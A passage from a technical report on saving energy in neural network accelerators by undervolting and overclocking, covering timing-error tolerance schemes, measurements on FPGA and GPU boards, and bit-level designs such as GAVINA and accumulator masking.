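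The timing error rate varies between layers because their weights and activations differ. At 65% of nominal voltage, the lowest setting in the study, the layer with the most errors had 2 to 20 times the error rate of the layer with the fewest, depending on the network. The later layers had the highest error rates in the two small networks, while error rates fell with depth in the two large ones.

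With a single voltage for the whole network, the worst layer limits the savings in all the others. Zhang and colleagues instead set a total error budget and chose a voltage for each layer as follows:

1. Sort the layers by their error rate at the lowest allowed voltage, starting with the smallest.
2. Divide the remaining budget by the number of layers left. This is the target for the next layer.
3. Give that layer the lowest voltage that keeps its error rate within the target.
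4. Subtract its actual error rate from the budget, and repeat for the next layer.

Suppose the budget is 12%, and three layers have error rates of 2%, 6% and 10% at the lowest voltage. The first layer's target is 4%, but its error rate is at most 2%, which leaves 10% for the other two. Each then gets a voltage at which its error rate is 5%. If the layers were handled in the opposite order, the two worst layers would get 4% each, and 2% of the budget would go unused.

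In all four networks, choosing voltages this way saved more energy than using a single voltage at the same accuracy. The method gives every layer the same error target, regardless of how sensitive the layer is to lost products, so a budget based on measured loss of accuracy might save more energy.

The error rates can come from simulation or from measurements on the finished chip. Zhang and colleagues designed a circuit for the on-chip measurement that counts the error signals in every column and increases area by less than 10%. Each chip could then have its own voltage settings.

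ThUnderVolt does not describe the regulator that would switch voltages between layers, and switching can be slow. The FPGA controller that Ben Ahmed and colleagues built took about 460,000 clock cycles per change. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the size of the middle layers in the study's speech network, needs 64 passes through the array, which take about 49,000 cycles for a batch of 256 inputs. With such a slow regulator, the array would be idle most of the time, so the method needs a much faster regulator or much larger batches.

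### Energy savings

Only 14 of the 40 flip-flops in each simulated MAC unit needed Razor protection, which increased power by 3.35%. Zhang and colleagues used 256 inputs per network to choose the voltages and 1,536 others to test them. They accepted an accuracy loss of up to one percentage point, or about 15 test inputs.

| Task | Accuracy with 8-bit numbers | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 98.15% | 56% |
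| Reuters, news topics | 91.32% | 56% |
| TIMIT, speech sounds | 73.91% | 50% |
| ImageNet, photographs | 76.33% (correct label among the top five) | 36.3% |

The ImageNet network is AlexNet, and only its convolutional layers ran on the array. These layers apply the same small set of weights across the whole image and account for more than 90% of AlexNet's computation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AlexNet tolerated fewer errors than the speech network partly because it chooses among 1,000 classes, so its top scores are likely to be closer together and a small disturbance can change the answer.

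The voltage can fall to 90% of nominal before timing errors appear, and that reduction accounts for about 20 percentage points of each saving. TE-Drop and lower voltages for individual layers cut energy use by a further 46% on MNIST and 21% on AlexNet, compared with running at 90% of nominal voltage.

The reported energy savings appear to cover the array alone. Zhang and colleagues found that adding ThUnderVolt to a design that already skips multiplications by zero cut its energy by up to 57.75%. This is exactly 1 − 0.65², the reduction in switching energy at the lowest voltage, with nothing subtracted for Razor or for the parts of the chip that stay at nominal voltage. If the array uses about 80% of the chip's power, as the researchers estimate, the whole chip would save about 45% on MNIST and 29% on AlexNet. Maras and colleagues also note that the power figures leave out memory, although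 their comparison lists the AlexNet saving as 45% instead of the original study's 36.3%.

### FATE and the cost of simulating late signals

The AlexNet result is less direct than the others. Simulating one image took eight hours on a 40-core server, so Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 randomly chosen columns out of 256 and measured their error rate. They then inserted random errors at that rate in the other 224 columns.

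Zhang and Garg tested this shortcut in *FATE* on the three smaller networks, for which they could also simulate every column. Sampling 32 columns made the simulation eight times faster, and the estimated timing error rates were off by 2% to 4% on average. Sampling works well partly because all the columns receive the same activations.

The second shortcut replaces the gate-level simulation with a small neural network called DelayNet, which predicts how long a MAC unit will take. Its 72-bit input consists of the current and previous activations, the current and previous partial sums, and the weight. The previous values matter because a signal is late only if it has to change. DelayNet predicts a delay rather than whether a timing error occurs, so the same predictions work for any clock speed.

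Training DelayNet on a million simulated operations took about ten minutes. DelayNet made the simulations 3 to 59 times faster, with the largest gain on the speech network, and its estimates of the error rate were off by 3% to 6%. With either shortcut, the predicted classification accuracy stayed within 2% of the full simulation's. Zhang and Garg estimate that simulating AlexNet on 256 pictures would take 7 to 48 hours instead of 384.

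These checks support the shortcuts at the high error rates where TE-Drop operates, but they are much weaker evidence when errors are rare. If one operation in 100,000 is late, a million training examples include only about ten late ones. DelayNet's typical prediction error was also 3.8% of the full delay range, large enough to misclassify many borderline operations as late or on time. The shortcuts are therefore better suited to finding the best operating voltage than to proving that a chip is free of errors.

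### GreenTPU and recurring errors

Random insertion treats errors as independent, but in a systolic array they can follow a pattern. Each activation moves along its row from unit to unit, so every unit in the row receives the same activations in the same order. If one multiplier is slow to process the change from one activation to the next, others may be slow too.

*GreenTPU* (2019), also from Utah State University, uses this pattern to prevent errors. It is designed for near-threshold operation, in which the supply voltage is only slightly above the level at which transistors switch on. Pandey reports in his dissertation that he simulated all 16.8 million combinations of an 8-bit weight and two successive 8-bit activations, and only 3.6% of them needed more than 60% of the clock period. When he ran 1,000 MNIST images, more than 85% of the error-causing changes recorded across each row repeated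 changes that had caused errors elsewhere in the same row.

GreenTPU gives each row a small table of activation changes that have caused errors. When Razor detects a late sum, the table records which bits differed between the two activations. A monitor checks new activations before they enter the row. If a similar change appears, the MAC units briefly switch from 0.45 V to 0.65 V as it passes through them. Each unit can connect to either of two supply lines, and Pandey estimates that switching between them takes less than one clock cycle at near-threshold speeds. TE-Drop handles errors the table fails to predict.

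The array runs without errors at 0.45 V and 67 MHz. Pandey kept the normal voltage at 0.45 V and tested eight classification tasks at higher clock speeds. TE-Drop alone was enough up to 1.4 times the original speed. At higher speeds, GreenTPU had about a hundredth as many timing errors as TE-Drop. On seven of the eight tasks, it ran at two to three times the original clock speed with an average accuracy loss of 3%. The short periods at higher voltage increased the array's energy use by at most about 6%.

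A version that raised the voltage only after an error occurred did little better than TE-Drop. Storing just one error-causing change helped considerably, so most of the benefit came from predicting errors.

The prediction uses only the activations, which is reasonable if the multiplier is the slow part of the MAC unit, as it was in Pandey's simulations. In the 2 nm array that Maras and colleagues simulated, the adder was the slow part, so delay also depends on the partial sum, which differs between columns because their weights differ. GreenTPU's table would probably predict fewer of the errors in such an array.

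### Errors too late for Razor

TE-Drop can correct a sum only if it arrives before Razor's second sample, half a clock period after the first. Razor may miss any sum that arrives later. At higher clock speeds, the half period gets shorter but the gates don't get faster. In near-threshold simulations from Utah State University, the share of errors that escaped detection rose steadily until the clock reached 1.7 times its original speed, then rose much more quickly.

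Undervolting can have the same effect. With the illustrative transistor constants from the start of this report, a path that barely meets the clock at 90% of nominal voltage takes about 154% of the clock period at 65% of nominal voltage, so its signal arrives slightly after Razor's second sample. Real 45 nm transistors would give a different figure, but the lowest voltages in the ThUnderVolt study may be close to the point where signals arrive too late for that sample.

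*Implementing a Timing Error-Resilient and Energy-Efficient Near-Threshold Hardware Accelerator* (Gundi, Pandey and colleagues, 2022) targets these undetected errors with a design called PREDITOR. Activations enter the array along a diagonal, so the number of active units rises to a peak and then falls during each matrix multiplication, and the number of errors follows roughly the same pattern. PREDITOR counts the detectable errors at the start, predicts when the peak will come and raises the voltage around it. This prevents up to about 68% of the undetected errors. On five of eight tasks, the array ran three to five times as fast as with TE-Drop, with an average accuracy loss of less than 3%.

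A more recent design from the same university adjusts time instead of voltage, giving extra clock cycles to operations it predicts will be slow. *Dynamic Slack-Aware Clocking for Near-Threshold Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* (Nadeem, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) bases this prediction on the number of bits that change or the number of high-order bits set to 1. In its simulations, about 80% of operations finished within one clock period and 15% to 20% did not. Slow operations were therefore a minority, whereas Maras and colleagues consider worst-case delays routine in systolic arrays. The best version improved energy efficiency by up to 1.55 times, with an average accuracy loss of 1%.

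### What the simulations leave out

All these savings come from simulated arrays, whereas the DNN Engine's results were measured on a fabricated chip. Zhang and colleagues ran their timing simulations before the gates and wires were laid out, so the wire delays were estimates. The simulations also assumed a steady supply voltage. In a real array, thousands of MAC units can become active at almost the same time and make the voltage droop, which would make many sums late at once. TE-Drop would then remove many products from the same outputs, a harsher test than the same number of errors spread over time.

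A gate-level simulation also doesn't normally capture metastability, because it treats each stored bit as a clear 0 or 1. A real chip would need some protection other than the usual chain of synchronising flip-flops, which is too slow for TE-Drop because TE-Drop has only half a cycle to detect a late sum and switch to the correct one.

Zhang and colleagues tested manufacturing variation only briefly. They simulated 50 chips with 5% random variation and found the same average savings, but did not publish the spread between chips. Variation matters more near the threshold voltage. In *STRIVE*, Gundi, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) simulated arrays in which a few very slow gates made particular MAC units fail repeatedly. Even multiplying by an activation of zero could give a wrong result, because the multiplier's output did not settle to zero in time. Their design finds the faulty units by running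 matrices with known answers, then permanently bypasses them. With 1% of gates affected, accuracy fell by less than 1% on eight tasks.

Measurements on real hardware also cast doubt on random error insertion. *Understanding Timing Error Characteristics from Overclocked Systolic Multiply–Accumulate Arrays in FPGAs* (2024) reports that a small overclocked array produced surprisingly few distinct wrong outputs. If the same few wrong values recur, their effects may add up across a network instead of averaging out as random errors tend to.

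## Ordinary FPGA and GPU boards run outside their rated settings

How far a chip's voltage can be lowered without causing errors depends on the manufacturer's guardband, the power supply and variation among transistors. Simulations rely on assumptions about all three, but researchers can measure the margin directly on many commercial boards, which let the owner change the supply voltage or clock in software. These boards have no Razor flip-flops and cannot discard a late product, so if a signal is late, the next step uses the wrong value.

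Several of the boards carry a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a configurable chip. It contains many thousands of small lookup tables, each able to act as any logic gate with a few inputs, along with multipliers, memory blocks and programmable wiring. Loading a configuration file connects these parts into a particular circuit, such as a neural network accelerator, and loading another file replaces it with a different one. The design software finds the slowest path in each circuit and reports whether it is fast enough for the chosen clock frequency.

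### A wide guardband and a narrow critical region

Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, ran five convolutional image networks on three Xilinx ZCU102 boards. The easiest task was telling cats from dogs, and the hardest was choosing among 1,000 kinds of object. Each board's 16 nm FPGA has a nominal core voltage of 850 mV and held three copies of Xilinx's own accelerator design, working with 8-bit numbers at 333 MHz. The core supply feeds the lookup tables, multipliers and wiring, which used more than 99.9% of the chip's 12.6 watts. On-chip memory has its own supply, so the errors should mostly be timing errors, not flipped memory cells.

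As the core voltage fell, the boards passed through three regions:

| Core supply (average) | Effect on the networks | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 850 to 570 mV, the guardband | No loss of accuracy | Rise to 2.6 times the nominal figure |
| 570 to 540 mV, the critical region | Accuracy falls to random guessing | Rise by a further 43% |
| Below 540 mV | The FPGA stops responding | None |

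The guardband is a third of the nominal voltage. Arslan (2020), in *FPGAVolt*, reports the same three regions on four older Xilinx boards, so the pattern is not limited to one model.

The V² rule accounts for a factor of (850/570)² = 2.2 in the gain within the guardband, and lower leakage can plausibly account for the rest. The 43% gain is harder to explain, because the same rule gives only 11% for a drop from 570 to 540 mV. Errors are not the whole reason, because power fell by 12% between 560 and 545 mV in error-free runs at a fixed 250 MHz, compared with the 5% expected from the rule.

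Whatever its cause, most of that extra efficiency is useless, because accuracy starts to fall as soon as the voltage drops below the guardband, and by 540 mV the chip's answers are random. The 28 nm DNN Engine kept its accuracy down to 55 mV below the voltage at which timing violations began, but it had circuits designed to tolerate them.

Slowing the clock restores correct results in the critical region. Salami and colleagues searched in steps of 25 MHz for the fastest clock that caused no loss of accuracy at each voltage. In this selection of their results, throughput, power and operations per joule are relative to the first row:

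| Core supply | Clock | Throughput | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 570 mV | 333 MHz | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 560 mV | 250 MHz | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 545 mV | 250 MHz | 0.83 | 0.74 | 1.12 |
| 540 mV | 200 MHz | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Running at 540 mV gives 25% more correct operations per joule than running at 570 mV, but the work takes 43% longer. Salami and colleagues also used a measure that combines speed and energy use, much like the energy-delay product. On this measure, 570 mV at the full clock scored better than every slower setting.

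A 5% cut in voltage requires a 40% cut in clock frequency. With the illustrative transistor constants used earlier, an ordinary gate would slow by only about 10%. Transistors with unusually high threshold voltages may explain the difference, since low voltage slows them most.

### Differences between boards and networks

The lowest safe voltage differed by 31 mV across the three boards, and the crash voltage by 18 mV. The 31 mV spread is as wide as the average critical region. A voltage just above the safe limit of the best board could therefore ruin the accuracy of the worst one, or even crash it, although both came from the same maker with the same part number. Arslan found a similar contrast in the on-chip memory of two identical boards. One had more than four times as many faulty bits as the other, in entirely different places, but on any one chip the faults stayed in the same places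 through 100 repeated runs.

The guardband was nearly the same size for every network, but below it ResNet-50 and Inception lost accuracy more readily than the others. Salami and colleagues link this to the large number of parameters in those two networks. That explanation is doubtful, because AlexNet takes up more than twice as much memory as either and they do not single it out. The difficulty of the task could explain the difference equally well, since AlexNet only had to tell cats from dogs, while ResNet-50 and Inception had to choose among 1,000 classes.

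Salami and colleagues shrank VGGNet in two common ways. They cut its precision from 8 bits to as few as 4, and separately pruned it, removing connections that contribute little. Both changes saved energy but made undervolting reduce accuracy more. The pruned network also crashed the board at 555 mV, compared with 540 mV for the unpruned one. The crash voltage therefore depends on the network as well as the chip, so a user who changes the network has to measure it again.

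### Training on undervolted AMD GPUs

Graphics processing units (GPUs), which train most neural networks, have a guardband too. Mendes, Tomás and Roma (2022), in *Decoupling GPGPU voltage-frequency scaling for deep-learning applications*, measured it on AMD's Vega 10 Frontier Edition and Radeon 5700 XT. AMD's software let them set voltage and clock independently. They wrote small test programs that each stressed one part of the chip, such as the arithmetic units or a cache, and lowered the voltage until results changed or the GPU crashed. On the Vega 10, multiply-accumulate operations stayed correct down to about 210 mV below the default at 1,600 MHz, and about 170 mV below it at 1,440 MHz.

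Four image networks trained at several voltages showed no meaningful change in accuracy. AlexNet reached 76.59% at the default voltage and 76.61% at 150 mV below it. The largest drop among the four networks at that lower voltage was about a quarter of a percentage point.

Lowering the GPU's supply voltage from 1.2 V to 1.1 or 1.05 V while keeping the clock at 1,600 MHz cut training energy by 20% to 24%. Some runs also finished slightly sooner because undervolting kept the GPU under its power limit. At the default voltage, heavy arithmetic pushed it over that limit, and it slowed itself down.

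The larger saving of up to 38% also involves a slower clock for every network, and its size depends on which settings it is compared with. AMD's own pairings of voltage and frequency include slower, lower-voltage settings that use about as little energy. For LeNet, the best setting was 1,270 MHz at 1.0 V, the same as the best of AMD's pairings, so its 38% saving required no undervolting. For the other three networks, the undervolted settings used 1% to 2% more energy than the best of AMD's pairings but finished training 6% to 10% sooner. The result also comes from only one GPU. Mendes, Tomás and Roma's earlier account of the work, *Exploiting non-conventional DVFS on GPUs*, gives the same training figures for the Vega 10 alone.

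The networks that Mendes and colleagues trained probably met few timing errors, if any. The settings that saved energy were at most 150 mV below the default voltage for their clock, and the arithmetic units had at least 170 mV of margin. Some errors are possible, because convolutions switch many parts of the chip on and off together, which makes the supply voltage dip, and they failed at higher voltages than the simple test programs did. Even so, the energy savings came from unused voltage margin. Mendes and colleagues present the steady accuracy as a sign that training tolerates errors, but it is poor evidence of how many errors training could survive.

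In tests of single layers just above the crash voltage, 98% of the outputs from fully connected layers were still accurate, and the relative error in the rest could be as small as 0.14%. Omidi and colleagues later deliberately induced faults on an NVIDIA GPU to make image classifiers harder to fool.

### Overclocking and failures in control logic

In an FPGA experiment published in November 2026, Tahmasivand and colleagues kept testing a circuit after its first errors appeared. At 0.65 V, its outputs stayed exact until the clock rose from 187.5 to 214 MHz. The circuit performs hyperdimensional classification, which represents each node of a graph as a string of 8,192 bits. It sets each bit by a majority vote among the node's neighbours, then counts the ones in each position across all the nodes. These 8,192 counts represent the graph, and software assigns it to the class whose average is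 most similar.

The method tolerates bit errors much better than a deep network does because its node states have no high-order bits, so a wrong bit there is only one among thousands that contribute to the result. In a simulation, randomly flipping one bit in ten changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. A similar error rate in the partial sums of an unprotected MAC array would ruin a deep network's accuracy.

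On the board, the errors grew in stages as the clock rose with the supply held at 0.65 V:

| Clock | Arithmetic | Control logic |
|---|---|---|
| 214 MHz | Wrong bits in one group of 64 lanes, accuracy unchanged | Works |
| 230 MHz | Most lanes of one processing element wrong | Hangs on one of six datasets |
| 250 MHz | A second processing element fails | Hangs on every dataset |

At 230 MHz, accuracy on the other five datasets stayed within one standard deviation of its normal value. This is a lenient test because the standard deviation on the smallest dataset is almost nine percentage points. The result at 214 MHz is more convincing because accuracy did not change, and each graph took 12% less time to process.

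The output was still exact at 0.65 V, the lowest voltage the board's regulator could supply, so the test did not find the limit of undervolting. Salami and colleagues measured boards with FPGAs from the same 16 nm family and saw no harmful errors until about 0.57 V. The two groups ran different circuits, so their limits may differ, but 0.65 V was probably still inside the guardband.

The hangs began in the logic that passes work between parts of the circuit. Before one part sends data to another, they exchange signals to confirm that both are ready. If a late signal makes one part miss the confirmation, each can end up waiting for the other indefinitely, and the network cannot average out the missing result. A wrong number in a MAC unit affects only one output because the unit starts afresh on the next, but control logic stores its current state, so a single wrong bit can leave it stuck regardless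 of later inputs. Other control errors send correct data to the wrong address or stop a transfer halfway.

The AMD measurements show the same hazard. When Mendes and colleagues stressed the second-level cache, the GPU crashed without first producing any wrong values, so a user watching only for wrong results would get no warning. The GPU tolerated lower voltages when requests to the cache came less often, so they attributed the crashes to the controller between the cache and main memory.

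Designers of custom chips can protect control logic separately. The DNN Engine gives it a 30% timing margin, and Fornt and colleagues lower the voltage of the arithmetic array alone. On an ordinary board, one supply typically feeds both the arithmetic and the control logic, so the owner cannot do this. This may partly explain why the critical region on the ZCU102 is only 30 mV wide.

### Finding the edge and keeping to it

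The basic procedure is to lower the voltage in small steps, compare the results with correct ones and stop at the first difference. The user has to do this for every chip, with the real workload, and be ready to restart the board after a crash. A test that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Tahmasivand and colleagues found no errors in 7,538 graphs at 0.65 V. If errors occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as about one graph in 2,500, at the 95% confidence level. A user who needs to be sure of a much lower rate has to run a much longer test or keep some of the guardband.

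Heat can increase or reduce how far a chip can be undervolted. Salami and colleagues varied the fan speed to hold an FPGA board at temperatures between 34 and 52 °C. In the critical region, a warmer chip was more accurate, and at 50 °C it could run at 565 mV with almost no loss of accuracy. Heat speeds up a transistor by lowering its threshold voltage, but also slows it down by making charge move less easily. The first effect is stronger when the supply voltage is close to the threshold. The AMD GPUs run at about twice the voltage, and their margin changed little up to 70 or 75 °C and then shrank. The FPGA therefore needs testing when cold, and the GPU when hot. Mendes and colleagues, who had measured their margins at 45 °C, added a rule that reduces the permitted undervolt above 70 °C.

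A fixed setting has to allow for the worst of these conditions, which brings back part of the guardband. The alternative is to adjust the voltage while the chip runs. VolTune, the FPGA voltage controller from Ben Ahmed and colleagues, can do this. It sends commands to the board's regulator over a standard two-wire connection and occupies less than 2% of the FPGA's logic. Its 2.3-millisecond response is fast enough to follow changes in temperature or task, but far too slow to counter a droop.

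Ben Ahmed and colleagues tested it on a communication link rather than a neural network. Two boards exchanged data at 10 gigabits per second while the controller lowered the transceivers' supply from 1.0 V in steps of 1 mV. The link was essentially free of errors down to 0.869 V, which saved 28.4% of the power. Accepting one wrong bit in a million allowed the voltage to drop another 5 mV, but raised the saving to only 29.3%. Near 0.80 V, the link began to lose large amounts of data. As on the ZCU102, almost all the usable saving came before the first errors appeared.

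VolTune can read the supply voltage every 0.2 milliseconds, but that reading does not show how close the logic is to failing. Ben Ahmed and colleagues leave the choice of safe limits to the user and automatic control to future work. They point to older FPGA designs that used an on-chip delay sensor to adjust the supply voltage and keep the timing margin constant as the temperature changed. Such a sensor can warn of a problem before any result is wrong, if its delay tracks that of the real critical path.

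Using VolTune on the core supply is also difficult because its controller is part of the FPGA's logic, so a setting that is too low could stop the controller before it can raise the voltage again. Salami and colleagues avoided this by using an external adapter. Limits enforced outside the chip's software would also help against an attacker who gains access to the same controls and deliberately lowers the voltage.

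Ageing is slower but harder to reverse. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, simulated ten years of use for a 256 × 256 systolic array in a 14 nm process. The array starts at 0.90 V, with a critical path that takes 96% of the clock period. Whenever ageing makes that path too slow, the supply voltage rises by 10 mV, and it reaches 1.02 V by the end. Each increase restores the timing but speeds up the ageing, so the next increase comes sooner. In one of the two transistor types, the threshold voltage rises by 105 mV over the ten years, compared with 73 mV if the supply stays at 0.90 V.

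Xie and colleagues propose slowing this cycle by accepting some timing errors before raising the voltage. They tested the idea on the language model LLaMA-3-8B, allowing its accuracy to fall by up to 0.5%. Six of the nine kinds of matrix product in the model then needed no voltage increase in ten years, and average power over the chip's life fell by 14%. However, that average assumes each kind of product runs on its own array. If all nine share one array at one voltage, the most sensitive kind determines that voltage, and its power saving was only 3.1%.

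An FPGA at 570 mV would age more slowly than this simulated array, because lower voltage puts less stress on the transistors. But its critical region is only 30 mV wide, so even a small drift from aging could change a board's results from exact to useless. A user who removes the guardband therefore has to retest periodically for the lowest safe voltage, or leave enough margin to cover aging in the years between tests.

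## GAVINA and a 2 nm design that keep errors out of the high-order bits

A timing error in a low-order bit does little harm. The timing analysis in *CREATE* found that such errors stay within the ordinary range of a network's data. A chip designer can therefore undervolt only the arithmetic that produces low-order bits, as Fornt and colleagues did in their GAVINA accelerator. Maras and colleagues tested a different approach on their simulated 2 nm array, letting the high-order bits fail and training the network not to need them.

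### One bit position at a time

An ordinary MAC unit multiplies two whole numbers in a single step, so their high-order and low-order bits normally share one supply voltage. GAVINA is bit-serial, which means it combines one bit of each activation with one bit of each weight in each clock cycle. Multiplying 3 (binary 11) by 5 (binary 101) this way takes six steps. Four of them combine two ones and contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 15. A mistake in the least significant step changes the answer by 1, while a mistake in the most significant step changes it by 8.

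The chip does this for whole matrices, using 73,728 one-bit multipliers that work in parallel. Trees of adders count the ones in each group of 576 outputs. Another circuit shifts each count to its place value and adds it to a running total. Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes 64 cycles, while multiplying 2-bit numbers takes four.

The array runs the most significant steps at a guarded voltage of 0.55 V, which is high enough to prevent timing errors, and the rest at 0.35 V with the same 50 MHz clock. A setting called G determines how many steps are guarded.

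Counts made at 0.35 V are often wrong, mostly in their own high-order bits, because the adder trees have carry chains too. The place value of each step limits how much these errors change the total. The top bit of a ten-bit count is worth 512, so an error there in the least significant step changes the total by 512. In the most significant step of an 8-bit multiplication, the shift would multiply that error by 16,384, to 8,388,608, which is the value of the top bit of a 24-bit sum.

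The voltage may have to change from one 20-nanosecond cycle to the next. Fornt and colleagues cite a converter whose output can change by more than 100 mV per nanosecond, though they did not design the regulator themselves. The converter would need about two nanoseconds for the 0.2 V step. A voltage change with VolTune, the FPGA controller, takes roughly a million times longer.

### Undervolting compared with fewer bits

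Simulations of the finished 12 nm layout gave these efficiencies, in trillions of operations per second per watt:

| Weights and activations | All steps at 0.55 V | Maximum undervolting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 3.56 | 6.52 |
| 4 bits | 12.52 | 23.78 |
| 3 bits | 19.37 | 38.13 |
| 2 bits | 45.87 | 89.32 |

Undervolting cut the array's power by a factor of up to 3.5, but the efficiency of the whole accelerator rose by less than a factor of two because the memories and other circuits still used their usual power. Maximum undervolting also reduces accuracy, so the practical gain is smaller.

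To measure that practical gain, Fornt and colleagues tested ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. A gate-level simulation of one picture took about two hours, so they built a statistical model that took 0.2 seconds. The model uses the correct count, the previous count and any errors in the neighbouring higher bits to estimate the chance that each bit of a count is wrong. Counts near a power of two fail more often, probably because a change such as 255 to 256 flips nine bits. On 30 pictures, the model and the full simulation gave similar accuracy.

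Fornt and colleagues then measured how strongly undervolting each layer disturbed the network's output, and guarded more steps in the sensitive layers. With this allocation, GAVINA was up to 20% more efficient, with negligible loss of accuracy. At the lowest precisions, the network tolerated less undervolting because coarse rounding had already disturbed it.

Quantization, which represents weights and activations with fewer bits, improves efficiency far more than undervolting does. Fornt and colleagues report an 18-fold gain from going from 8-bit to 2-bit numbers, although their table gives about 13-fold without undervolting. Going from 8 to 4 bits gives a 3.5-fold gain. They conclude that accelerators limited to 8-bit arithmetic cannot compete by undervolting alone. In their comparison, GAVINA with 2-bit numbers and no undervolting was three times as efficient as an undervolted 8-bit array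 from 2019. However, this comparison treats 2-bit and 8-bit operations as equal, and a 2-bit operation carries much less information and can reduce the network's accuracy.

Two other designs apply selective undervolting to 8-bit arithmetic. *X-NVDLA*, by Afzali-Kusha and Pedram, modifies an open-source accelerator so that only the low-order bits of its MAC array run at reduced voltage. The number of these bits is fixed in hardware, whereas GAVINA can change its setting while running. X-TPU instead undervolts whole multipliers and chooses each voltage according to how much the output matters to the network. Maras and colleagues list energy savings of 41.5% for X-NVDLA and 35% for X-TPU, with accuracy losses within 1%. Fornt and colleagues caution that the X-NVDLA energy figures are extrapolated from earlier measurements, not obtained from a synthesised accelerator.

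### Reordering the additions

In *READ*, Zhang and colleagues made timing errors less frequent by adding the products of non-negative weights first, but outputs computed together have to share one order of addition.

They illustrate the solution with a small layer of four inputs and four outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 4 | −5 | 5 | −1 |
| Input B | −10 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
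| Input C | 9 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Input D | −2 | 3 | −6 | 3 |

Suppose the array handles two outputs at a time and every activation is 1. In the order A, B, C, D, the partial sum for output 1 goes from 4 to −6 to 3 to 1, so it changes sign twice. Outputs 1 and 2 make a bad pair because their weights have opposite signs for every input, so any order that puts the positive weights of one first puts the negative weights of the other first.

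Outputs 1 and 3 have matching signs, so the order A, C, B, D suits both. The partial sum for output 1 is then 4, 13, 3 and 1, and never turns negative. Outputs 2 and 4 can share the order B, D, A, C. If each sum starts at zero, the partial sums for the four outputs change sign a total of five times in the original order and once after regrouping.

Sorting the inputs without regrouping the outputs reduced the timing error rate 4.9-fold on average. Grouping outputs with similar signs first raised the reduction to 7.8-fold. Zhang and colleagues calculated these rates for a 15 nm array after ten years of ageing, with 5% fluctuations in voltage and temperature. The extra hardware is a lookup table for fetching activations in the new order. It needs less than 2 KB for a layer with 1,024 input channels.

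The simulated array was only four columns wide. The benefit shrinks as more outputs have to share an order, so a 32-column or 256-column array would probably gain less. The sorting rule also assumes that activations are never negative, as after a ReLU. Many transformer layers take in both positive and negative activations, so the sign of a weight does not determine the sign of its product.

Reordering also leaves the remaining errors as large as before. If each output takes 1,000 operations and one operation in 10,000 is late, a 7.8-fold reduction in late operations lowers the share of wrong outputs from nearly 10% to about 1.3%, but a few errors in the top bits can still ruin a network's answer.

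### Where errors fall at 2 nm

Maras and colleagues simulated a 32 × 32 array in which each MAC unit keeps its 24-bit partial sum in its own accumulator until the output is complete. The array nominally runs at 0.7 V and 2 GHz, but its safe clock at 0.5 V is only 1 GHz. They wanted to recover some of the lost speed without raising the voltage.

The errors stayed almost entirely within the top seven bits only when the simulation left out transistor variation. With large but realistic variation in threshold voltage, they reached down to bit 12. Slow transistors near the start of a carry chain delay every later carry, so more bits fail to settle before the clock edge.

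Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers alone left the error rate about the same, because both use the same 24-bit accumulator. Small operands can produce the addition −3 + 5, which needs a carry across 21 columns, as easily as large ones can.

Maras and colleagues next injected errors from the gate-level simulation into ResNet-50. Errors in a single slow MAC unit, out of 1,024, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. One unit computes only about a thousandth of a layer's outputs, but an output in the next layer can depend on thousands of those outputs.

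### Masking the unsafe bits

Maras and colleagues mask the unreliable high-order bits and use only the ones below. This works because carries travel only from low bits to high bits, so a late carry at the top cannot change the lower bits. If the top bit is late when the accumulator computes −3 + 5, it holds −8,388,606 instead of 2, but its lowest 14 bits are still 00 0000 0000 0010, which is 2. The answer is exact as long as the correct total fits into the remaining bits.

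The chip also stops sending the clock signal to the masked flip-flops, a technique called clock gating. This saves energy because the clock network and registers use about 35% of the array's power. Masking and gating add 1.7% to the cell area. The unused bits remain available for layers that need a wider sum.

In effect, the chip can narrow its accumulator to allow a faster clock. The simulations gave the following trade-off at 0.5 V. The energy-delay product is relative to that of the nominal 0.7 V array, and efficiency is in trillions of operations per second per watt.

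| Clock | Safe bits | Power | Energy-delay product | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | 24 | 90 mW | 1.45 | 22.7 |
| 1.2 GHz | 22 | 109 mW | 1.24 | 22.5 |
| 1.4 GHz | 19 | 117 mW | 0.99 | 24.5 |
| 1.6 GHz | 17 | 124 mW | 0.80 | 26.4 |
| 1.8 GHz | 14 | 125 mW | 0.63 | 29.4 |
| 2.0 GHz | 11 | 120 mW | 0.49 | 34.1 |

Different layers can run at different clock speeds while the voltage stays at 0.5 V. The chip therefore doesn't need the fast voltage regulator that GAVINA and ThUnderVolt require, but it still has to switch clocks between layers.

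Masking protects the result only while the bits in use remain reliable. With 14 bits, the top bit is worth 8,192, the size of the whole positive range. If an unexpected voltage droop makes that bit arrive late, the result can be as useless as one with an error in bit 24, and masking does not detect the error. The number of safe bits therefore needs its own guardband.

### How small the weights must be

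A network can use a 14-bit accumulator only if its sums fit into 14 bits. Maras and colleagues took the necessary condition from Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024), in *A2Q+*, who wanted cheaper accumulators and were not concerned with timing errors. For a signed accumulator with P bits and activations with N bits, it is

‖w‖₁ ≤ (2^P − 2) / (2^N − 1)

Here w is the list of integer weights for one output, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The formula also assumes that the weights add up to zero.

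The proof bounds the output for the worst possible input. Since the weights sum to zero, the positive ones total ‖w‖₁/2 and the negative ones total −‖w‖₁/2. The output is largest when every positive weight is multiplied by the highest possible activation and every negative weight by the lowest. These N-bit activations differ by 2^N − 1, so the largest output is (2^N − 1) · ‖w‖₁/2. The condition follows from keeping this output at or below 2^(P−1) − 1, the largest value a signed P-bit accumulator can hold. The most negative output has the same magnitude, so it fits too.

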